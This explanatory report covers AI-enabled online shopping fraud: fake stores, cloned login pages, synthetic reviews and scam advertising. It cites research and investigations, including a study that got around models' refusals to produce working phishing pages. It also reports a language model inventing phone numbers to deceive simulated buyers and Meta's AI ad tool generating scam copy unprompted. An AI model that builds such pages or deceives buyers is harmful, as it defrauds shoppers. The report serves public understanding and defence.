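# AI-enabled fraud, fake websites and impersonation in online commerce

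## How shoppers decide whom to trust online, and how fraud exploits it

Online shopping fraud is deception that takes money, card details or goods from people who trade over the internet. It includes shops that never ship anything, copies of real shops and banks, callers who pretend to work for either, and customers who buy on credit under invented names. These frauds are older than generative AI, which means systems that produce text, pictures, speech, video or computer code on request. Those that write prose and code and hold a conversation are called large language models. Generative AI matters here because text, pictures and code are nearly all that a stranger sees of an online seller.

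A shopper sees an advertisement for an $80 winter coat, clicks on it, and lands on the site of a shop they have never heard of. They can't handle the coat or visit the shop in person. They have only the web address (perhaps with a padlock beside it), the page design, the photographs, the reviews, the contact details and the payment options to go on. Shoppers can learn something from each of these, but usually less than they suppose.

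### What each sign proves

A web address identifies the domain the browser has reached, but it does not prove who registered that domain and controls what appears there. An address that joins a famous brand's name to the word "outlet" may belong to anyone who paid the registration fee.

The padlock means that the browser has an encrypted connection to that address, so nobody can read the card number in transit. Whoever runs the site still receives it. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (*It builds trust with the customers*, 2022) showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar web shop. Only 11% took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more, while 51% thought it meant they could safely enter data. Of those who saw the page with a padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with the order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. The researchers concede that a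 survey like this invites people to hunt for clues, so the effect in ordinary shopping may well be smaller. Most respondents talked about the shop's look, structure or content. When asked where they would click to find out more, only 6% of the padlock group chose the address.

Shoppers rely heavily on a site's design when deciding whether to trust it, but a good-looking page shows only that somebody made or copied it. *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?, describes tools that build a whole site, including the checkout, from a few instructions, though it doesn't document any specific fake store built that way.

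Product photographs don't prove that a seller has the goods. Fraudsters could always copy them from a real shop, but a careful buyer could sometimes find the original with an image search. An AI-generated picture has no original. How well people can spot one by eye depends a good deal on the picture. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave 165 people a set of deliberately difficult cases, and they got 54% right, barely better than guessing. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) re-examines data in which young adults correctly identified 84.7% of AI-made portraits, ranging from 80% to 89% depending on the generator. Neither study was designed to test product photographs.

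The results for reviews are worse. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones with only 50.8% accuracy, about the same as chance. Language models did no better. The paper concludes that review systems now need trustworthy proof that the reviewer bought the product. A "verified buyer" label on the coat shop's own page doesn't provide that proof, because the seller can add it to a fake review.

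A phone number or street address is useful evidence once a shopper calls the number or looks the firm up in a register, but most of its effect comes from reassuring shoppers who haven't checked it. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten language models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, which offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. The wariest buyer wanted some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 of the conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid in all 16. The buyers were simulated and could not make calls, so the experiment shows how far an unchecked number reassures a language model, and only suggests how far it reassures a person.

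The payment method is a different sort of sign because it affects what shoppers can do after they pay. A shopper who pays by card can ask for a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment. A bank transfer offers no such route. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals on platforms with secure payment persuade victims to pay by bank transfer instead. A seller's insistence on a bank transfer is therefore a useful warning sign.

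TrustedSite's *The State of Ecommerce Trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of what makes shoppers distrust a site. 65% named a price too good to be true, 59% typos and bad grammar, 56% a name they had never heard, 46% missing contact information, and 40% a lack of trust badges, which TrustedSite sells. Fraudsters can use language models to avoid the typos, as Which? also warns, and a contact page takes a minute to write. The price is harder for them to change because it is often what attracts the victim.

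### Why the signs used to work

These signs were never proof, but they worked to some extent because faking them took money, skill or time. An honest shop that expects to trade for years can spread that cost over many more sales than a fraudster who expects to vanish within weeks. Economists call this costly signalling. A signal separates good sellers from bad ones when it is too expensive for the bad ones to send. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge one another's written messages, lists three qualities that make a signal credible: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and it costs the sender something. According to the paper, generative AI may weaken all three in writing.

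*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a "mimic" who picks signals to convince a "dupe" of some quality the dupe cannot observe. In equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the dupe cares about catching it. Few online shoppers care enough to spend an evening investigating a shop before buying an $80 coat.

The best evidence that a signal loses its value when writing becomes easy comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, and bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and that effort predicted who would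 finish the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Neither finding concerns shops, but a well-written "About us" page looks like the same kind of signal.

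Even without AI, fraudsters had already made the browser's padlock icon an unreliable sign of trust. Phishing sites pose as trusted organisations to collect passwords and card numbers. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* reports that the share with a padlock rose from about 5% in late 2016 to 49% two years later, as the necessary certificates became free. Digital Transactions' *Phishing Gets Even Fishier As Online Criminals Turn a Security Protocol* puts the share at 77.6% by the second quarter of 2020. In 2023 Google's Chrome team said "nearly all" phishing sites had the padlock and announced that Chrome would drop the icon, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*.

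### The main frauds, told apart

The coat can go wrong in several ways, and the names for them get muddled.

In a **purchase scam**, the buyer pays for something that never arrives or does not match its description. (UK Finance uses the term only when the goods or services never arrive.) Scammers usually do this through a fake store, a website that poses as a shop to take money or card details, or to sell goods by lying about what they are or who sells them.

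In **phishing**, the fraudster uses an order as a pretext to get the shopper's private information. A text message about a held parcel leads to a page that asks for a card number, or a copied login page collects a password. The industry's Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG, 2026). This count does not measure how many of the attacks used AI.

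**Impersonation** means posing as a particular real person, business or public body. Phishing nearly always involves impersonation, but a purchase scam need not, since a fake store can use an invented name. In the United States, nearly one in three fraud reports in 2025 concerned impostors, according to the consumer regulator (FTC, 2026).

A **synthetic identity** is a fabricated person. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes fraudsters who create one by combining pieces of personal information, for example a real child's identity number with an invented name and birthday. This usually deceives the lender, or the shop that ships goods on credit to a customer who does not exist.

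**Account takeover** is gaining control of someone else's existing account. It often follows phishing. The fraudster uses the stolen password to log in as an established customer and orders coats on the saved card.

All of these frauds can also be classified by who made the payment. If a shopper sends $80 to a fake store, that is **authorised** fraud, because the shopper chose to pay, even though they were deceived. If a phisher uses the shopper's card number elsewhere, that is **unauthorised** fraud. Refund rules treat the two very differently. UK Finance further divides authorised fraud into two types. With a "malicious payee", the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a fraudster. With "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a genuine firm, but a fraudster diverts the money, typically by impersonating that firm or a bank.

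Some frauds are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. A victim who reads out a one-time passcode has helped the thief without making any payment, and UK Finance classes the resulting card fraud as unauthorised. Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's standard for payments made directly from a bank account, reports that newer scams increasingly blur the distinction. In another scheme that UK Finance describes, a fake seller on social media keeps a customer's payment and uses a stolen card to buy the item from a genuine shop. The customer may well receive the item and notice nothing, while the loss falls first on the owner of the stolen card.

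### Fraud before generative AI

These frauds were already operating at scale before language models could generate a shop front. *Design Elements that Promote the Use of Fake Website-Detection Tools* (Zahedi, Abbasi and Chen, 2013) described fake websites as a major source of online fraud, with losses in the billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) cited a consultancy's judgement that synthetic identity fraud was the fastest-growing financial crime in the United States. Its victims were often children, the elderly or the homeless, who are less likely to check their credit records. Organised groups manipulated search results to direct Japanese buyers to fake shops, and *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) traces such groups through data that begin in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

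These operations needed people to write the pages, translate them and answer the victims. In the worst cases, according to UN estimates that Squire cites, criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that fraudsters who send advance-fee emails, which promise a fortune in return for a small payment up front, save labour by using a story that most people recognise at once. People who reply but never pay waste the fraudster's time. An absurd story drives them off early and leaves the few who are likely to pay.

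### The fraudster's accounts

Herley's point is about costs and takings, and a simple version of the whole account fits on one line:

profit = n(cv − k) − F

Here n is the number of people the fraudster reaches, c the share of them who pay, v the amount each victim pays, k the cost of contacting one person, and F the fixed setup cost, such as building the store. In an invented example, a fake coat shop reaches 100,000 people at 3 cents each, one in a thousand pays $80, and the site costs $2,000. The 100 victims pay $8,000 in total. After spending $3,000 on contacting people and $2,000 on the site, the fraudster keeps $3,000.

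| Invented case | c | F | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Cheap store | 0.1% | $100 | $4,900 |
| Cheap store that persuades twice as many | 0.2% | $100 | $12,900 |

Persuading more people to pay can matter more to a fraudster than cutting production costs. In this example, making the store almost free adds $1,900 to profit, and doubling the share who pay adds another $8,000. No saving on production could match that doubling, because the fraudster's total costs were only $5,000 to begin with.

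Real values for these terms are incomplete. For k, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalised phishing email at $0.002 to $0.004, excluding the cost of finding the address and delivering the message. A fake store that buys advertisements pays the market rate for them whether a person or AI wrote the copy. For F, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in CHOICE's *6 ways to spot a scam shopping site* says that criminals need "very little financial outlay" to set up a store and can be taking orders within hours, though he does not attribute this specifically to AI.

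AI changes the economics of fraud most in conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) uses a model much like the one above, in which an attempt costs the fraudster's time at an hourly wage plus a fixed charge for things like computing. A language model replaces most of that time with a little computing. Squire's 1,200 complete conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, for both sides. At that price a fraudster can afford to talk to doubters, which largely removes Herley's reason for telling an absurd story. How far AI raises c among real shoppers is much less certain. Squire's buyers paid in 61% of conversations, but they were language models instructed to want the furniture.

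The table also holds n fixed, which makes the expensive store look better than it is. At the starting point, each person reached yields an average of 5 cents after the cost of contact, so a $2,000 store must reach 40,000 people to break even, and a $100 store only 2,000. If the hosting company removes each site after it has reached 10,000 people, the expensive store loses $1,500, while the cheap one makes $400 and its owner can open another the same day.

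## Generating fake stores and cloned login pages

The $100 coat shop is hypothetical, but an actual fake store need not cost much more. It has six parts: a web address, the code behind the pages, a catalogue, pictures, a story about the seller, and a checkout. AI can now produce all of these except the address and the part of the checkout that connects to a payment company. But fraudsters could already copy most of them from honest shops, so we can't tell from AI's abilities alone how many fraudsters use it to make fake stores.

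### The parts of a fake store

Fraudsters have to buy a fake store's address from a domain registrar. A language model can suggest names, but it can't supply the reputation that makes some of them valuable. BogusBazaar, a criminal network whose fake shops the German security company SRLabs traced back to 2021, typically picked expired domains that still had a good reputation with Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Online Stores Scam Over 850,000 Shoppers*. Other fraudsters misspell a real store's address. Scamwise's *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* (2026), a warning from a company that checks websites for shoppers, describes a beach-towel brand whose clone used an address one letter off.

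BogusBazaar built its pages with WooCommerce, Zen Cart and OpenCart, free software that many honest shops also use, but someone still had to install it and arrange the pages. The AI website builders that Which? describes do that work and usually put the finished pages online too. In *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, McCarty Carino (2026) reports that the security firm Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated sites in 2025, impersonating almost 200 brands. The count depends on Netcraft's judgement of which sites AI had generated. McCarty Carino probably came across such a site too, while shopping for Davines hair products on a phone.

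The easiest way to fill a fake store's catalogue is to copy a real shop's. Lagonsin's *Fake shop scams more than double in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a warning from Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast security software, about cloned stores that take logos, product pictures and reviews from legitimate businesses. A language model can then reword the stolen descriptions so that searching for an exact sentence no longer leads to the original. Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* reproduces product descriptions from scam stores that show signs of having been written with a language model, though this is an inference from the wording.

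AI-generated images are most useful to fraudsters when there are no real photos to copy. Scamwise has noticed stores selling products that don't exist, such as seeds for impossible flowers and gadgets that appear only in AI-rendered videos. Fraudsters can also use AI to invent a seller, such as an elderly craftsman, which once required an actor or a stolen photograph.

A language model can create only part of a fake store's checkout, where the fraudster gets paid. It can write a form that asks for a card number and passes it on, but it can't supply a merchant account with a payment company, which asks who the merchant is. Some fraudsters obtain one anyway. The security company Silent Push found a network of scam shopping sites that abused PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Google Pay.

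### Three ways to profit from one

Suppose the coat shop is a clone that copies a real brand's shop and offers the coats at 65% off. When the shopper types in a card number, the page immediately sends it to the fraudster's server, and the fraudster uses it to start a separate payment. The bank sends the shopper a one-time code, and the page asks for it. The shopper enters the code to complete the order, and the fraudster uses it to approve the other payment. IntelFusions' *Fake shop network behind card theft passes 250,000 sites* (2026) describes checkouts that capture codes in this way. The discount is only bait, so the price of the coat hardly matters to the fraudster. *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026), by the security company Sicuranext, describes a kit in which the payment always "fails" at the end, so the shopper isn't left waiting for a parcel.

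A shop that never delivers makes its money from the $80 the customer pays. Scamwise calls these shops "ghost stores" and counts them separately from shops that ship counterfeits or junk. One owner can run both schemes. BogusBazaar's operators first took victims' card details and in some cases later sold the same people counterfeits, according to heise online's *BogusBazaar*.

The third kind of store ships a product but lies about who is selling it. *Visual investigation*, an ABC News report by Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), describes how Denny Svehla, a musician in Illinois, saw an advertisement from a man who said he had made flat caps by hand since 1973 and was about to close his workshop. Svehla, who has run his own business for decades, wanted to help, so he placed an order and added a tip. A delivery update then showed the caps coming from mainland China, and when they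 arrived he thought the quality was poor. At least three sites, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, made much the same pitch. A representative of George's Caps defended the quality of the goods but did not address whether George was a real person.

ABC identified dozens of such retailers. Its reporters checked for AI using online detection tools and expert analysis, and also investigated the businesses. A lamp boutique claimed an address on one of New York's most expensive streets but had left no trace there. A clothing shop appealed for sympathy with a photograph of its smashed windows. Detection tools rated the photograph as entirely AI-made, but such tools make mistakes, so a result for one picture is weak evidence. The reporters also found four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, recited the same script about making lamps.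 These videos are hard to explain innocently and support a strong inference that AI was used.

### How well language models build phishing pages

Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether language models can generate fake pages that both look right and work, though they tested cloned login pages rather than whole shops. In *PHISHGEN*, they had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo. Earlier researchers had checked whether a generated page contained a login form, but Ji and colleagues submitted made-up login details on each page to see whether it stored them.

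Ji and colleagues tested 14 models, four of which they classed as commercial. Six others were small open models, which anyone can download, and the last four were "uncensored" versions of open models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The models worked from written descriptions, sometimes with a screenshot or the real page's code. The researchers assumed a fraudster with little programming skill, who might discard a bad page and ask again but would never edit the code. They tightened the instructions and had the models redo 9,383 unsatisfactory pages. The final set contained 30,192 attempts.

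In a study by Ji and colleagues, the models refused only 3.2% of requests for cloned login pages. The study deliberately tried to get around refusals, so this rate does not apply to ordinary requests. GPT 5 refused most often, about 19% of the time overall and 24% for Wells Fargo, and its refusal rate understates how cautious its output was. Most of the pages it did produce were generic login forms without the brand's name, and 347 of its failures were pages that redirected visitors without saving their passwords. The researchers do not go so far as to attribute this to its safety training.

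When the models did not refuse, 96.2% of their outputs displayed properly as web pages. Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online to compare generated pages side by side with the real ones and score the likeness from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The mean score was 2.02, or about "slightly similar". To explain their scores, raters mostly cited style and layout, followed by missing or broken logos. The models put the brand's name on 84.4% of the pages but a recognisable logo on only 18.2%. The missing logos also helped many pages evade a detector that checks for logos.

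A score of 2.02 may make these pages seem safer than they are. A victim doesn't have the real page open next to the fake, and many people couldn't describe the layout of their bank's login page from memory. There is also no comparable score for the phishing kits that criminals use, so it is impossible to say whether 2.02 is low compared with pages that already fool people.

The functional test allows a comparison with real kits. Of the pages that displayed, 38.7% captured and stored the login details. The most common failure, with 7,061 cases, was a page that seemed to accept the details but saved nothing. In another 4,028 cases, submitting the form got no response.

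| | Mean likeness (1 to 5) | Share that stored the login |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 3.05 | 89.7% |
| Llama 4 | 2.36 | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 2.94 | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3, best of the small open models | 2.67 | 50.5% |
| GPT 5 | 2.20 | 33.6% |
| Daredevil, best of the uncensored models | 1.88 | 29.3% |
| Real phishing kits | not rated | 57.8% |

The 64 phishing kits that imitated one of the four brands came from a collection of 4,409 that investigators gathered between 2021 and 2025. Ji and colleagues confirmed that 37 of the 64 worked, or 57.8%, which is a lower rate than three of the models achieved. That figure counts 13 kits as failures because they could not be verified; they still had a blank where the buyer would enter a destination for the stolen passwords. Without those 13, 37 of 51 kits worked, or 73%, which is slightly better than Gemini. With so few kits, the margin of error is about 12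 percentage points either way, and only GPT 4.1 is clearly ahead of them.

The uncensored models almost never refused, but they performed badly, rarely exceeding 45.4% even when the researchers asked them outright for a phishing page. Ji and colleagues conclude that willingness and competence are separate, and that capable models that fraudsters can persuade to help pose a greater risk than weak models that never refuse. That seems right for the models tested. But all four uncensored models were small, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and a large model without refusals might do far better.

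The results are also ageing. The newest model tested is a version of GPT 5 from November 2025, and GPT 4.1 is seven months older. All 14 trail the best models of December 2026, many of which work as agents that run and correct their own code. On a first trial run, such an agent would catch a mistake like a form that saves nothing. Ji and colleagues also allowed no human repairs, so a fraudster with a little skill could have done better even with the old models.

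Generating a page with Gemini took 22 seconds and cost $0.002, while GPT 5 took 93 seconds and cost $0.71. Including the cost of failed attempts, a working page costs about a third of a cent with Gemini and a little over $2 with GPT 5. These figures exclude the web address and hosting. Page generation is part of the fraudster's fixed setup cost, F, and at Gemini's price it adds almost nothing to that total. Copying an existing kit, however, costs nothing.

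### What investigators found behind real stores

In September 2026 the German security company nebty published its findings on a network of about 119,000 domains that duplicated real shops. nebty's *DoppelCart* describes it as probably the largest fake-shop network documented, and the company put the addresses in a public database that brands can search. The domains all ended in .shop and made up 2.72% of the .shop addresses that nebty examined, according to Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026). They imitated more than 44,000 brands, with a median of two clones each, though a few brands, such as SodaStream and Daniel Wellington, had over 30. Some of the fake shops loaded their pictures directly from the real company's servers.

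ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) reports that more than 105,000 of the stores were still active when nebty scanned them. It cautions that the number of domains is not the number of victims. IntelFusions reports that the security company Recorded Future had raised the total to about 261,700 by November. New sites appeared fastest in June and July. Around 40% of the sites that Recorded Future had seen before mid-October were still online.

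Nobody has shown that DoppelCart's operators used AI. Malwarebytes mentions AI website builders in its account of the network, but only as general background. The evidence linking the sites is that 96% of the confirmed shops had identical build files (the files that make up the shop's front end) and ran on just 27 back-end shop systems, which is what a shared template would produce. AI could have written the template, and one group could run all the shops, but neither has been shown.

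FakeShop is Gen's name for a single template that fraudsters reuse across brands and countries. According to Lagonsin, it accounted for 10.1 million of the 114.2 million fake-shop attacks that Gen's software blocked in the first half of 2026. One busy site can produce thousands of blocked attacks, so these figures don't measure the number of sites or victims. Here too, AI use is at most an assumption, as it is for the more than 20,000 domains in Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026). Those domains shared a template identifiable by the odd browser-tab slogan "Unrivaled selection only for you."

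In October 2026, Sicuranext described a kit, running on a single server, that had produced more than a thousand sites impersonating 71 real brands, mostly in beauty, fitness and skincare. Criminals had used that server alone to steal almost 10,000 card numbers. Based on the kit's code, a couple of megabytes in all, Sicuranext says that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote it. The company also says that the operation ran mostly by itself. Several criminal groups repeatedly hacked one another for control of the server.

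The most quoted figure on AI in fake stores comes from Scamwise, and it is hard to interpret. Between March and October 2026, users sent the company more than 250,000 shopping sites to check. Its system classed over 100,000 of them as definite or likely scams, and 74% of these used AI-generated content, according to Focal News' *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026). Focal News points out that people tend to submit sites that already look suspicious, so the sample doesn't represent online shops in general. A bigger problem is that neither Focal News nor Scamwise's own page explains how the system recognises AI content or how much of it a site must contain to be counted, so a site with one AI-reworded product description might qualify.

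Honest shops also use AI for their product descriptions. Without the comparable share for the roughly 150,000 sites that Scamwise's system did not flag, the 74% can't show that scam stores use AI more than honest ones do. The figure could also be partly circular if the system treats AI-written text as a sign of a scam, though Scamwise doesn't say that it does. Scamwise does say that a young domain is one of its strongest warning signs, so its finding that 40% of the flagged stores were less than 90 days old calls for caution.

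### Whether the fraudsters needed AI

Fake stores were cheap to build long before language models could build them. BogusBazaar set up its shops semi-automatically with WordPress, ordinary software for building websites. SRLabs found that it used more than 75,000 domains and took over a million orders between 2021 and the spring of 2024. Phishing kits were mass-produced too. Ji and colleagues cite research in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit, and further work in which kits with the same landing page appeared on about 47 domains on average.

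The objection is stronger when a kit produces many shops. Suppose a programmer charges $5,000 to write a kit that produces 1,000 shops. The programming costs $5 per shop, so an AI that wrote the whole kit for free would save the fraudster at most $5 on each. With 100,000 shops, the saving is at most 5 cents per shop. Fraudsters don't need AI to reopen a shop after a takedown either. Pogorelec (2026), in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*, reports how quickly the sites return, and anyone who has kept a copy of the files can restore a site that quickly.

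The objection holds up well for the big networks. Claims that AI is behind the growth of fake stores often conflate that growth with the use of AI. The full title of Netcraft's *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* attributes a 110% rise in fake stores between August and October 2024 to language models, but the figure includes every fake store Netcraft identified, however it was made. Scamwise says AI has "industrialized" the trade, but BogusBazaar was already operating on an industrial scale in 2021.

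The objection has two limits, however. First, $5,000 is a small sum for a gang with 1,000 shops, but it could stop a beginner who has no programmer and doesn't know where to get a kit. Second, Sicuranext's case suggests that a language model can now write the kit, which then does the copying, so AI and templates are not entirely separate alternatives. Nobody has measured how many newcomers have entered the trade this way.

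The second concerns how investigators find these networks. Identical build files connected DoppelCart's shops, and a slogan in the browser tab connected the 20,000 shops that Malwarebytes mapped. A fraudster who had AI write every shop from scratch would leave fewer shared traces, and the shops would never appear in a report as a network. The best-documented cases are therefore probably those where AI mattered least. It is unclear how much this skews the picture, because AI-made pages can also look very similar. In the PhishGen test, 73% of the pages fell into their own model's largest group of lookalikes.

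The clearest gain from AI is in the cap stores, where there was no real shop to copy. The retiring craftsman, his workshop and his 53 years at the bench had to be invented, and a template can't supply them. Dabo (2026), in *AI-driven scam stores put retailers on alert*, reports a similar pattern from Mastercard, which says that scam merchants use AI for customer reviews and deepfake videos as well as for the sites themselves. A moving story has little effect on the fraudster's F, but it raises c, the share of people who pay, and perhaps also v, the amount they pay, since ABC found these sellers charging a premium for inferior goods and Svehla even added a tip. ABC's report doesn't measure how many extra buyers an invented craftsman brings in, which would require showing shoppers the same caps with and without him.

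## Advertisements, reviews and endorsements that lead shoppers to fake sellers

Denny Svehla came to the cap seller through an advertisement, as many victims of fake stores do. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts reported losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025. More than 40% of the people who lost money this way said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an ad, and most of those buyers received nothing.

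Shopping scams drew the most reports but not the largest losses. Of the $2.1 billion that U.S. consumers lost to social media scams in 2025, investment scams took $1.1 billion and romance scams $298 million, which leaves about $700 million for everything else, including fake stores. Among Meta's platforms, Facebook accounted for $794 million, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

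Yearly losses reported to the FTC more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, from $261 million to $1.2 billion. ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022, so the figures give little support to the idea that AI started the increase. Reported losses grew by another 75% over the next three years. AI may well have contributed to that later growth, but the figures don't separate scams that used it from scams that didn't.

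### From the advertisement to the checkout

To attract customers, the owner of the fake coat shop might open an advertising account on a social network, upload a picture of the coat with a line about a closing-down sale, and choose whom to reach. The network's software screens the ad, then enters it in an auction whenever a suitable user opens the app. On a search engine, the owner would instead bid on words such as "winter coat" to reach people who already want one. Anyone who clicks the ad lands on the fake store, a page or two from its checkout.

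Some fraudsters get past the screening by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to the platform's checkers and the scam to everyone else. PPC Land's *Meta sues scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam* covers lawsuits that Meta announced in February 2026 over cloaking and "celeb bait", ads that misuse celebrities' faces.

The ad auction favours sellers who ship nothing, because they can bid more for each click. In an invented example, 2% of the people who click on an ad for an $80 coat buy it. A fake store takes in $1.60 per click. An honest shop that keeps $20 of each sale after paying for the coat and postage makes 40 cents per click, so the fraudster can bid four times as much and still break even. If a better video raises the share who buy to 3%, the fraudster can bid up to $2.40 per click, while an honest shop using the same video tools can bid only 60 cents. The example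 somewhat overstates the fraudster's advantage, since some victims will get their money back through chargebacks and an honest shop's customers may return.

Scammers who buy ads can also target people by age, interests or shopping habits, just as real businesses do, according to the FTC. The platform's software may then improve on their selection. A late 2025 investigation based on internal Meta documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, found that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system shows users what seems to interest them. Herley's advance-fee fraudsters needed an absurd story to find the few people likely to pay, but Facebook does some of that sorting automatically for advertisers.

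In November 2025 Horwitz also tested what AI adds by placing ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Meta's rules on get-rich-quick schemes should have stopped them. Instead, Meta's advertising software offered him ten AI-made variants, with new pictures of people who don't exist and new text about a "proven system" for earning a weekly income. It also offered to run them all and move his budget to whichever worked best. Horwitz declined and ran only his own version. More than 20,000 people saw it, and over three dozen got in touch. He told them it was a test.

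In this test, AI wrote scam copy without the advertiser asking for it. The test doesn't show how many real fraudsters accept such offers, or whether the variants would have drawn in more people than the original. Fraudsters don't always need new pictures, either. In Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*, a maker of horse and pet grooming tools complains that Facebook ads for counterfeits used photographs taken from its website.

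### Accounts that fraudsters can afford to lose

Advertisers that Meta bans can come back under another name. Reuters found that most advertisers needed only a user account, and that Meta often didn't check the name, birthdate, and email address or phone number required to open one. An analysis by Meta in 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta replied that it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

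Fraudsters can also rent an account with a better reputation. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and when its software flags an ad from one of their accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days. The agencies share accounts with smaller resellers. Horwitz got his test ads onto Facebook through three of these resellers, even though he told all three that he meant to break the rules. Each charged a signup fee of $30 or less, so replacing a banned account costs even less than replacing a $100 store.

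### What Meta earned and what it has done since

Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to the Reuters investigation. That figure includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, among other things, although people often quote it as Meta's income from scams. A narrower estimate in the documents is about $7 billion a year from scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud. Meta showed its users some 15 billion of those ads a day. Both estimates cover ads whether or not they were made with AI.

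Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he wouldn't give a corrected number. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers it suspected of fraud only when its software was at least 95% certain. Below that level, it charged them more in the ad auction to deter them. Stone said that scam reports fell and revenue dipped slightly in tests of these "penalty bids", so the policy may have done some good. In the coat example, though, the fraudster could still outbid the honest shop by two to one even if the surcharge doubled the price of a click. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 and described the same policy as charging fraudsters extra to advertise, according to The Next Web (2026).

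In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was also not allowed to take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said the figure was a projection and not a hard limit.

Meta's staff knew that checking every advertiser's identity worked. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost from advertisers who would drop out. Taiwan made such checks compulsory, and its digital ministry credits its stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam ads. In its own tests, Meta found an immediate drop of at most 29% in the places that required verification. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system and set up a portal for reports. Meta also found that its software showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

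Meta (2026) has since said that verified advertisers will bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, and that the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from ads, so the unverified tenth would still come to around $20 billion. That is more than the disputed estimate of its 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods. Much therefore depends on how well Meta can distinguish low-risk businesses from scammers posing as them.

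A Meta spokesperson also told KTVU that the company took down 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them (*Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*). Those numbers don't show how many scam ads Meta missed, or how many people saw the removed ads before they came down.

American courts have given Meta some early wins. A federal judge threw out a suit over fraudsters' property ads in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Two proposed class actions, the cases most directly about AI, claimed that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment scams costing people nearly $30 million. A judge dismissed both for now because federal securities law barred the claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The role of the AI tools therefore remains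 undecided. Other suits continue, including one by Santa Clara County in California, which seeks penalties and restitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). In a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, the two sides disagree about whether Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post, covers paid scam ads. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) quotes the federation's answer, "that is not the law".

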